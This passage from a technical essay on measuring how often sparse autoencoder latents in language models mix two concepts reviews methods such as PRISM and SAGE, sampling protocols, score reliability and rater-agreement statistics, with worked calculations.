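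The model did this three times. If a latent is counted once for each time it appears in the figures, the majority verdict was coherent for 76 of the 99 appearances, mixed or ambiguous for four, and only a token form, such as capital letters or leading spaces, for 19. The mixed or ambiguous latents make up 4% of appearances, or 5% if the token forms are left out. Neither percentage estimates the composite rate in the dictionary, because these latents appeared in the figures for their role in particular examples. The "mixed or ambiguous" category also combines latents that have two concepts with latents that are just unclear.

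The three runs agreed on 93.4% of the 91 distinct latents, but runs of one model on one prompt can repeat the same mistakes. The majority verdict matched one researcher's original rating for only 81.8% of appearances. Where they differed, the model usually chose "coherent". The researcher may have been too strict, or the model may have missed second concepts, and only further adjudication would settle it.

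The table compares the three second looks with the design of a blind audit.

| Latents examined | Random draw | Judged monosemantic first | Label hidden | Composite latents counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labelled latents from Gemma Scope 2 | Yes | No | Not stated | No, combined with incoherent ones |
| 50 latents that passed the filter | Yes | Yes, by a language model | No | No count given |
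| 91 latents shown in figures | No | No | Yes | No, combined with ambiguous ones |

### PRISM

Another way to look for second concepts is to divide a latent's examples into groups and label each group separately. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this automatically. (PRISM is unrelated to Sparse Readout Prism.) Their method works on both neurons and latents:

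1. It runs a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and averages the unit's activation over each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly from the 99th percentile of these averages to the top.
2. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into five clusters.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they share.
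4. The five descriptions become vectors in turn, and the method averages the cosine similarity over all ten pairs.

Kopf and colleagues call this average the polysemanticity score, although a *high* value means the descriptions are similar and the unit looks monosemantic. They don't set a cut-off between monosemantic and polysemantic units, so the method doesn't give the share of latents that are composite.

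They illustrate it with neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which a 2023 OpenAI list had called "possibly monosemantic". Its new descriptions include quantities (numbers and time periods), personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The neuron resembles the cases that a composite rate counts, but it is a single neuron rather than a latent, and layer 47 is not one of the three GPT-2 XL layers from which Kopf and colleagues drew their random sample. The three descriptions may also overlap instead of covering three kinds of example, since a sentence like "I waited a year" fits all three.

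Across four models, the latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier set of SAEs for Gemma 2, looked the most monosemantic at every layer tested. That would be encouraging if their descriptions were accurate. To check this, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts from each description, then compared the unit's activation on these texts and on 1,000 control texts. The score is an AUC, the share of pairs in which the text written from the description activates the unit more than the control text does. The table gives averages over about 60 units per model. The single descriptions in the last column come from an earlier method.

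| Units | Best of PRISM's five descriptions | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For latents, even the best of the five descriptions scores only 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance. Picking the best of five also inflates the score. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled descriptions between GPT-2 XL neurons, the average fell to 0.52, but the best of five still scored 0.65. They don't report this control for latents. Five vague or inaccurate descriptions can also resemble one another, so the similarity of the Gemma Scope descriptions is weak evidence that the latents are monosemantic.

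The low scores may partly reflect how the AUC treats latents that are rarely active. Many pairs of texts will tie because the latent has zero activation on both, and the formula as printed gives ties no credit. A latent that was inactive on every control text and active on 54% of the texts written for it would therefore have an AUC of 0.54, though its description would be fairly good. If ties counted as half a point, as is usual, the same score would mean that the latent was active on just 8% of those texts. The Gemma Scope average of 0.43 is easier to explain if ties count for nothing, since a useless description should otherwise score about 0.5.

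The human check covered only six units. One co-author looked at five clusters of text for each unit, without seeing the descriptions or knowing which unit it was. The co-author labelled each cluster and rated how consistent the unit's labels were, from 0 to 1. For one unit, Gemini and the co-author both mentioned units of time for most clusters. For another, they agreed on special occasions and US presidents but labelled the other clusters differently.

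Kopf and colleagues describe the correlation between the ratings and the automatic scores as high but give no figure in the text. With six items, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.99. The co-author saw clusters that PRISM had already made, so the check tests the descriptions and the score but can't show whether the clusters correspond to different concepts.

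### What forcing five clusters does

PRISM divides every unit's examples into five clusters, regardless of how many concepts the unit represents. Suppose a latent responds only to the word "however". The clustering model reads the whole excerpt, so the clusters may be about politics, sport, cooking, law and travel. If Gemini describes the marked word, the five descriptions will be almost identical and the latent will correctly look monosemantic. If Gemini describes the surrounding topics instead, the latent will look composite.

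Topics do seem to affect the descriptions. Kopf and colleagues note that Gemini tended to add context to obvious concepts, while the human annotator named just the concept. The five descriptions of one Llama neuron were often hardly more alike than descriptions of five different neurons. Those neurons may respond to many concepts, but the descriptions would differ just as much if they described the surrounding topics.

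A calculation shows what the average similarity can reveal. Assume again that two descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 if they concern the same concept and 0.2 if they don't. The score then depends on how the five clusters are divided between concepts:

| Division of the five clusters | Pairs that mix concepts | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All five on one concept | 0 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Four on one concept, one on another | 4 of 10 | 0.56 |
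| Three on one concept, two on another | 6 of 10 | 0.44 |
| Five different concepts | 10 of 10 | 0.20 |

As with direct comparisons of examples, a single broad concept can score as low as a composite.

Clustering has an advantage when the second concept is rare. If that concept supplies 5% of the examples, or 50 excerpts, a direct comparison gives 0.74, only slightly below the 0.80 of a clean latent. If those excerpts form their own cluster, the PRISM score is 0.56, which is easy to notice. But k-means may not separate them. It reduces the total squared distance between excerpts and the centre of their cluster, and dividing a large, varied group often reduces that total more than isolating a small one. The 50 excerpts could then join a cluster of several hundred. Gemini is given only 20 excerpts from each cluster, so its sample might include none of the 50, and the latent would score about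 0.80.

Using more clusters would make it easier to separate a rare concept, but would also split a single concept into more pieces. Kopf and colleagues leave the effect of the number of clusters to future work. Auditors could use the clusters to arrange the examples so that they don't overlook a small group. They would then merge clusters that share a concept and apply the written rule to the clusters that remain.

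### Testing several explanations

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write new text that tests explanations of a latent, whereas PRISM only sorts existing text. GPT-5 reads the ten examples that activate the latent most strongly and proposes several explanations (four in the main experiments). For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent, and the system measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or tries another sentence. A latent counts as polysemantic if GPT-5 accepts several explanations that don't overlap.

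One latent in a Qwen3-4B transcoder ended up with two explanations. (A transcoder is a close relative of an SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input.) The latent is active on "amnesty" and on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These words share no ordinary meaning. They don't fit a spelling pattern neatly either, because the last three contain "mst" but "amnesty" does not, and the latent is inactive on "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which also contain it. It is a good candidate for a composite latent even if word forms count as concepts.

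However, a latent can have two accepted explanations without representing two concepts. Han and colleagues mark the two parts of an explanation for a "terrestrial" latent as separate meanings, but the second part is weak activation on "aquatic" when it appears in a list with "terrestrial". That looks more like a side effect of the first pattern than another concept. The second explanation for a "suddenly" latent concerns the comma and the "was" in "Suddenly, there was". If we called every latent with two accepted explanations composite, we would count both of these.

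Re-examination can also reveal labels that are merely too broad. Neuronpedia describes one latent as responding to English contractions with "n't". When the system tested it, "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, and only "can't" did.

Han and colleagues tested ten random latents from each of four layers in three models, 120 in all. In every layer, text written from the final explanations activated the latents more often than text written from Neuronpedia-style explanations. The improvement was largest for layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the success rate rose from 12% to 67%. Han and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 latents had more than one distinct concept. If they had counted these using a written rule for telling concepts from side effects, the estimated share would have had a margin of error of at most 9 percentage points.

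### Testing labels for false positives and misses

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels for neurons rather than latents. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and score the labels by simulation. From the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, Huang and colleagues drew 300 at random, as an audit should. They tested each label for false positives and misses. For false positives, GPT-3.5 listed words that fit the label, and the researchers put these in sentences to see whether the neuron responded. For misses, they found text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the label.

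They summarised the results with two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{tests that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{tests that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{tests that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{tests that activate the neuron}}$$

Even among the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the labels covered only half of the activating tests. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence and was active in another about Philadelphia.

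The original scores did not predict which labels would do well. Their correlation with F1, a combination of precision and recall, was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Each score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label's error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always look perfect.

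A recall of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the neurons are composite. The activating text that a label misses may have nothing in common, or a slightly broader label might cover it. But any second concept would be in that missed text, so the test could become an audit if auditors also read the missed examples without the label and decided whether enough of them shared a concept. The rate for neurons would probably not carry over to latents, since researchers train SAEs because neurons mix concepts.

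An audit should report recall separately, because some other measures are much less sensitive to a missing concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether measures fall when some of a concept's labels are missing or extra ones are added. For the final layer of an image classifier, recall fell in 96% of cases with missing labels, but precision fell in only 48%. With extra labels, precision fell in 99% of cases and recall never fell. The audit should also report precision, because a label that listed everything would have perfect recall.

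### Matching latents to annotated concepts

Some image collections come with a list of attributes that people have marked as present or absent in each image. This gives researchers concepts that they did not choose after reading the examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to test SAEs for the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

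For each attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, the method finds the latent whose activity best matches the annotations. It sets aside the images that this latent accounts for, then finds the best match for the rest, repeating this until another latent no longer helps. An attribute can therefore match several latents. A latent can also match several attributes, and it is a candidate composite if two of them have no natural broader attribute in common.

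Counting these latents would probably miss many composites, because the method favours precision. It ranks latents by

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where P is precision, R is recall and β is at most 1. Suppose that 100 images show a striped belly and another 100 show a red beak. A composite latent is active on all 200, and a clean latent is active on 40 of the striped bellies and nothing else. With β = 1, the composite latent is the better match for stripes, at 0.67 against 0.57. With β = 0.5, the value that Klotz and colleagues recommend, the clean latent wins by 0.77 to 0.56. That is sensible for finding latents that represent stripes, but the composite latent may end up with no match at all.

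A latent can also match two attributes because they often occur together. To deal with this, Klotz and colleagues created pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and measured whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. The same pairs could identify composite latents. Adding either stripes or a red beak alone would activate a latent for "stripes or red beaks". A latent for stripes would respond only to the stripes, even if the two attributes often occur together. A latent for the conjunction would respond to adding one attribute only if the other was already present.

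Klotz and colleagues do not use the pairs this way. Their matching score is an average over attributes and their test of changes is an average over image pairs, so neither gives a share of latents. The approach is hard to extend to language because no list covers everything a text can be about. Zhang and Wang point out that monosemanticity can be checked directly only when the true relations between concepts and latents are known, as they are in synthetic data. With ordinary text, a latent may respond to a concept that nobody annotated.

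## How the choice of examples changes the count

Two auditors who apply the same written rule to the same latent can disagree if they see different examples. A latent often has many more weak activations than strong ones, so its 20 strongest examples and 20 random ones may have no text in common. If a second concept appears only among the weak activations, an auditor who reads only the strongest examples will miss it.

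### Strongest examples, bands and random draws

The simplest protocol shows only the strongest activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, illustrates each latent with texts from its top 20 activations. Other researchers sample at random from all activations, or divide them into bands by strength and sample equally from each.

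Bands can have equal widths or equal counts. Equal-width bands divide the range from zero to the maximum activation, as Bricken and colleagues did with their 11 intervals. A few strong activations then get as many places in the sample as thousands of weak ones. Equal-count bands each contain the same share of the activations. *DECODE* (2026), which diagnoses failures in automatic labelling, takes five examples from each of four such bands, or 20 in all. Like a random draw, this gives every activation the same chance of selection, but it also guarantees that each quarter is represented. As one would expect, Paulo and colleagues found very similar score distributions for labels based on random draws and labels based on equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the activations.

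Suppose 10,000 texts activate a latent, with strengths from 0 to 10. The strength is below 2.5 for 7,000 of them, between 2.5 and 5 for 2,000, between 5 and 7.5 for 800, and above 7.5 for 200. Most of the texts are about Socrates. The rest are about Los Angeles, and their strengths all fall in one of these four intervals, where they are mixed evenly with the texts about Socrates. The table gives the chance that a sample of 20 texts contains none about Los Angeles.

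| Strength of the Los Angeles texts | Number of them | Strongest 20 | Five per equal-width interval | Five per quarter of activations | 20 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | 500 | 100% | 69% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 to 7.5 | 500 | 100% | 1% | 33% | 36% |
| Above 7.5 | 100 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 82% | 82% |

Auditors who read only the strongest examples will miss any second concept with weaker activations, however common it is, while those who read a random sample will usually miss one that is strong but rare. In the bottom row, Los Angeles accounts for 1% of all activating texts but half of those with activations above 7.5. Half the alarms from a monitor with a threshold of 7.5 would therefore be false, yet four out of five auditors with a random sample would find no Los Angeles texts in it.

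A mixed sample protects against both problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one with up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. For the latent in the table, a sample of 30 chosen this way would miss Los Angeles 36% of the time in the top row, 33% in the middle row and less than 0.1% in the bottom row. Including the ten strongest examples almost eliminates the risk in the bottom row but doesn't reduce it in the other two.

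Sampling by equal-width intervals distorts how common a second concept appears. In the middle row, roughly three of the 20 examples (16%) would be about Los Angeles on average, although the true share is 5%. To recover the true share, auditors can multiply the concept's share in each interval by that interval's share of all activations, then add the results. Here only the third interval contains Los Angeles examples, so the total is 62.5% × 8% = 5%. If the rule for calling a latent composite sets a minimum share, auditors should apply it to this weighted figure.

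Researchers can also choose examples for variety. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests a method that selects 16 of 64 candidate texts, repeatedly adding one that shares few content words with those already chosen. This should be good at finding second concepts, because a text about Los Angeles shares few words with texts about Socrates. But it will also pick out unrelated oddities, and its sample can't show how common the second concept is.

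The choice of examples affects the label as well as the audit. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed to describe the whole range of activations. They tested each label on ten examples from every tenth of the range and on 100 inactive texts. Labels from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive texts, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened, which a test using only strong activations would have missed.

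Labels based on examples from the whole range were sometimes too broad. A label like "proper nouns" can hide a second concept that appears in the wider sample, so auditors need to read the examples themselves even when the explainer saw a wide range.

### The chance of missing a second concept

Let q be the probability that an example selected by the protocol belongs to the second concept. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − q. If the n examples are independent, the probability that none of them does is

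$$P(\text{none}) = (1-q)^n$$

At q = 5% and n = 20, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Auditors may also dismiss a single odd example as noise. The probability of seeing at most one is

$$P(\text{at most one}) = (1-q)^n + nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

which is 74% for the same values. An auditor who needs two examples to recognise a concept would therefore miss about three in four latents of this kind. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of at least one example takes 59 examples, because n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

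The last column of the table applies the rule suggested earlier for a blind audit, that at least three of 40 examples must fit the second concept.

| Share q | None among 20 | At most one among 20 | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one | At least three among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 98% | 299 | 1% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% | 59 | 32% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 29 | 78% |
| 20% | 1% | 7% | 14 | 99% |

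At q = 5%, even 40 examples would usually contain too few from the second concept to satisfy the rule. Having a 95% chance of finding at least three would require reading 124 examples. That is a lot for one latent, so an audit of ordinary size can only detect second concepts above a certain share, and auditors should state that share.

These figures can change a published count substantially. Suppose that 19% of the latents on a list are composite, all with q = 5%, and that auditors flag a latent once they have seen two examples of the second concept. Even if they make no other errors, they would flag 5% of the latents on that same list after reading 20 examples of each, 11% after 40 and 15% after 59.

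The formula is accurate only if the value of q is. In the first row of the earlier table, Los Angeles supplies 5% of all activating texts, but q is zero if the protocol shows only the 20 strongest. Showing the 59 or 200 strongest wouldn't help, since (1 − 0)ⁿ is 1 for every n. If a study reports the number of examples but not how it chose them, readers can't calculate what it could have missed.

The count also depends on whether the examples are independent. Several passages from one long document about Los Angeles are closer to one example than to several. Taking at most one passage per document avoids this problem, but it changes q if the second concept appears mainly in a few long documents.

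Automated scores are a poor way to detect that a sample is too small. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* notes that scores in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline were flat between 10 and 60 examples. Over that range, the chance of missing a concept that supplies 5% of the activating texts (q = 5%) falls from 60% to 5%. Scores can stay flat despite this because naming such a concept raises balanced accuracy by only 0.025. If 30% of latents had such a concept and the explainer named it whenever it appeared in the sample, going from 10 examples to 60 would raise the average score by only about 0.004.

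### What the weak activations contain

A wider sample contains more weak activations, which can belong to a second concept, a concept related to the main one, or no concept at all. It can be hard to tell which, as with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge from the largest of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. They had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations against the label, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label cleanly identifies. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge and received high ratings. Weaker activations included similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose this latent and three others because they had straightforward interpretations, so a typical latent may be harder to interpret.

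*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, objects to naming a latent after its strongest examples, which it compares to calling water "the drowning liquid". It points out that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent was rated irrelevant to the bridge, and estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations. It also criticises the use of examples from evenly spaced intervals, which can make strong activations seem common, and suggests printing each interval's share of activations next to its examples. An auditor needs the same shares as weights to correct a sample drawn from equal-width intervals.

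The objection is a good reason to distrust the label as a description of all activations, but it doesn't show that the latent is composite, because the irrelevant texts may have nothing in common.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why latents become less specific at low activations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a latent may respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas. In either case, a single concept can explain the weak activations. Some weak activations may also be noise from interference between directions. Alternatively, the SAE may have failed to separate two features, which could leave a composite latent, or the label may be slightly wrong. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is correct.

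The similar bridges and monuments look like related ideas. Whether they make the latent composite depends on whether the set of concepts fixed in advance includes "famous landmarks". To test the irrelevant texts, an auditor could read half of them, note any concept that several share, and check whether it is more common in the other half than in text where the latent is inactive. If it is, the latent probably responds to that concept. If no concept passes this check, the texts are more likely to be noise, although a rare concept could also fail by chance.

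How much the weak activations matter depends on the use. A reader's reply to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes weighting each activation by its strength, because removing weak activations damages the model's predictions somewhat, but less than removing strong ones. If 10% of activations fit the label and are on average ten times as strong as the rest, they supply 53% of the latent's total activation.

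A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't each time a latent activates, so the unweighted share matters more for monitoring. The post describes a system that shuts down an AI when a "code error" latent is active. Responding to every weak activation would cause many false alarms, while raising the threshold would let some real errors through. In the discussion, the critic suggests ignoring activations below about half the maximum. Auditors can do the same, as long as they state that the composite rate applies only above that cut-off. The latent that activates below 2.5 on Los Angeles would then count as monosemantic, and a monitor with the same cut-off would never respond to Los Angeles.

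### The same unit in different corpora

The corpus, or collection of text, that examples come from can change a unit's apparent meaning even if the sampling protocol stays the same. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this early on in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model. They took 624,712 sentences from four corpora and found the ten from each corpus that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

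Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that most strongly activated a neuron or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, but in only four of the 29 random sets. The patterns often changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. That average is probably based on few neurons, because the 25 sets are the total for all four corpora.

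These results don't show that the neurons represented 2.5 concepts each, because both annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, which nobody would expect to have a special meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that BERT places similar sentences close together and that each corpus occupies its own region, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will often resemble one another. A pattern in the top ten may therefore reflect a cluster in the corpus and be weak evidence of what the unit represents.

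SAE latents are less prone to this illusion than BERT neurons because they are inactive on most text. A corpus that lacks a latent's concept will often supply few examples or none, whereas any corpus will supply ten top sentences for a BERT neuron, which has a value on every sentence. But a latent's weak activations can still mislead. If a corpus never mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest examples for a Golden Gate Bridge latent might all be about other monuments, and an explainer would probably label it as a latent for those monuments.

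One response is to use a varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict particular next tokens, using the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets. Each set of top examples came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in certain contexts, such as ordinary prose. The top examples can therefore miss the second concept even when the corpus contains it.

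An audit can instead take a fixed number of examples from each of several corpora. Suppose a latent's second concept is Los Angeles, which accounts for 20% of its activating texts in news articles and none in philosophy papers. An auditor who reads 20 random examples from the news will miss Los Angeles 1% of the time, and one who reads 20 from philosophy will always miss it. An auditor who reads ten from each will miss it 11% of the time, without needing to know in advance which corpus contains it. The reported share of composite latents then applies to this mixture of corpora, and a user with different text may encounter the second concept more or less often.

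### How far scores change between draws

The examples vary by chance even when the protocol and the corpus stay the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects automated scores. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored the labels with four metrics (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity). They varied one part of the procedure at a time, comparing four corpora, five random draws of examples, two explainers, and the original wording of each label with three paraphrases. For each draw, they selected ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the latent most strongly, then wrote and scored a new label.

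To measure agreement, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here σ²_between is the variance between latents in their underlying scores, and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. An ICC of 1 means that each latent gets the same score every time. At an ICC of 0, a latent's score on one draw does not help predict its score on another. If latents' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and repeated scores of one latent also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues describe values below 0.5 as poor.

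The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What varies | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

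Purity and simulation have ICCs of about zero across draws. A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one latent differ as much as scores of different latents. This version of the ICC also falls if every score in one draw is higher or lower than in the others, even if the latents keep their order. Such a shift can't fully explain the low ICCs, because the order changed too. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as they would by chance, or less.

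A score with an ICC of zero is useless as a first check on individual latents, because composite and monosemantic latents would pass at the same rate, apart from chance differences. Averaging over several draws helps only if the ICC is above zero, so no number of draws would help for simulation and purity. By a standard formula, the average of k draws has a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). For detection, five draws would raise reliability from 0.18 to 0.52 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.28 on Apertus.

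The labels remained similar from draw to draw on two automatic measures. Most of the variation in scores therefore probably didn't come from explainers finding Socrates in one draw and Los Angeles in the next. But these measures can give a high score to two labels that differ in one important word, so they are a poor way to look for second concepts.

The low agreement may be partly due to a shortage of activating texts. In a sample of 10,000 short texts from the Pile, only 143 of the 258 active Pythia latents had at least ten activating texts. Unless the pools of 100 came from a larger sample, many must have been incomplete or included texts that didn't activate the latent, and labels based on such texts would vary more. The draws also contain only strong examples, so comparing them can't show how much scores would change if the strongest activations were replaced with a random selection.

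Van der Ben and colleagues test whether a score is repeatable (reliability), not whether it measures interpretability (validity). A reliable score can still fail to detect composite latents. If every draw contained only texts about Socrates, a composite latent labelled "Socrates" could get the same high score each time.

Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret than low agreement between draws. A latent that detects a pattern in Python code may deserve a high score on GitHub code and a low one on Wikipedia, so the scores could differ because the latent is specialised, even if they are reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that specialisation explains all of the disagreement, because agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. For simulation and purity, chance differences between draws would be enough to produce poor agreement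 between any two corpora, even without specialised latents.

The average scores varied much less. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that using examples from outside the SAE's training data made little difference. But the latents that score well can differ between corpora, so two teams using different corpora could report nearly the same average and still pass largely different lists of latents to their auditors.

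## Rater disagreement and correcting the count

Two auditors who read the same examples of a latent can disagree about whether it is composite. They may divide concepts at different levels of detail, one may have missed some of the evidence, or one may have been careless. Adding more raters can reliably correct only for carelessness.

### What more raters can fix

An auditor who counts word forms as concepts will judge the latent for "cookies" to be a single concept, and one who doesn't will flag it as composite. A vote among ten auditors would only show which view was more common, so the written rule described earlier is needed to settle such cases.

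Auditors miss evidence when they don't recognise a second concept or when their examples contain too little of it. Adding auditors who know about different subjects can help with recognition. If the examples contain too little evidence, the added auditors need to read different ones, and pooling their examples works better than counting their votes. As calculated earlier, an auditor who reads 20 random examples and needs to see two from a second concept that makes up 5% of them on average flags the latent 26% of the time. If three auditors each read 20 different examples and the majority decides, they flag it only 17% of the time. One auditor who reads all 60 examples and follows the same rule flags it 81% of the time.

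Auditors tend to make careless mistakes on different latents, so a majority vote removes most of them. If each auditor misses an obvious second concept 20% of the time, at random, a majority of three auditors will miss it 10% of the time and a majority of five will miss it 6% of the time.

Using rater disagreement to correct the count doesn't work for mistakes that raters share. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that annotators often labelled latents by topic, such as "text about politics", and ignored grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Ten annotators with that habit would make the same mistake and agree with one another.

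### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two auditors judge 100 latents. Each flags 10 as composite, and they have five of these in common.

| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A clears | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 latents, which sounds impressive. But two people who each flagged 10 latents at random would agree on 82 on average, one that both flagged and 81 that both cleared. Cohen's kappa measures how far the auditors improve on chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

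$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable and values above 0.8 strong, so these auditors' kappa is below the acceptable level. With only 100 latents, the 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from about 0.16 to 0.73.

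Kappa is low here because composite latents are rare. When both auditors clear most latents, they would agree on most of them by chance alone, so each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. If each auditor had flagged 50 latents, 45 of them in common, they would still have agreed on 90, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

*From Input to Output* reports that two researchers agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail verdicts about the interpretations of 40 latents, with a kappa of 0.826. These figures imply that about a third of the verdicts were in the smaller category. If only 10% had been, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.58. The researchers agreed on only 70.0% of the relation labels they assigned, which have more than two categories. Chance agreement on these labels would have been only about 29%, so kappa was 0.576, higher than for the auditors who agreed on 90%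 of latents.

Some researchers prefer other measures when a category is rare. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports that annotators agreed on 95% of their labels on average, but kappa suggested only moderate agreement. The paper recommends reporting percentage agreement and a measure such as Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and in that study it was 0.945. For the two auditors, AC1 would be 0.88, twice their kappa, mainly because it gives more credit for the 85 latents that both cleared. But the auditors agreed on only five of the 15 latents that either of them flagged, and anyone estimating a composite rate needs to know that. Auditors should therefore publish the whole table, whichever measure they use.

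### From the flagged rate to the composite rate

Even auditors who agree perfectly can be wrong, so the flagged rate needs correcting for their errors. Let p be the flagged rate and π the composite rate on the audited list. Let Se be the auditors' sensitivity, the share of composite latents they flag, and Sp their specificity, the share of monosemantic latents they clear. Every flagged latent is either a composite that the auditors caught or a monosemantic latent that they flagged by mistake, so

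$$p = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi) = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\pi + (1 - Sp)$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

If auditors flag 25% of latents with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.5, or 30%. In a sample of 100 latents of which 30 are composite, they would flag 18 of the 30 and 7 of the other 70, for a total of 25. If their specificity is 0.8 instead, the same flagged rate gives 0.05/0.4, or 12.5%, because most of the flagged latents would be mistakes. Specificity has a large effect because most latents on the list are monosemantic. A change of the same size in sensitivity, from 0.6 to 0.7 with specificity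 still at 0.9, would only lower the estimate to 25%.

Lee and colleagues show that the flagged rate overestimates the true share of composite latents, π, when π is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), underestimates it when π is above that value, and is correct only when π equals it. For a sensitivity (Se) of 0.6 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.9, the value is 20%.

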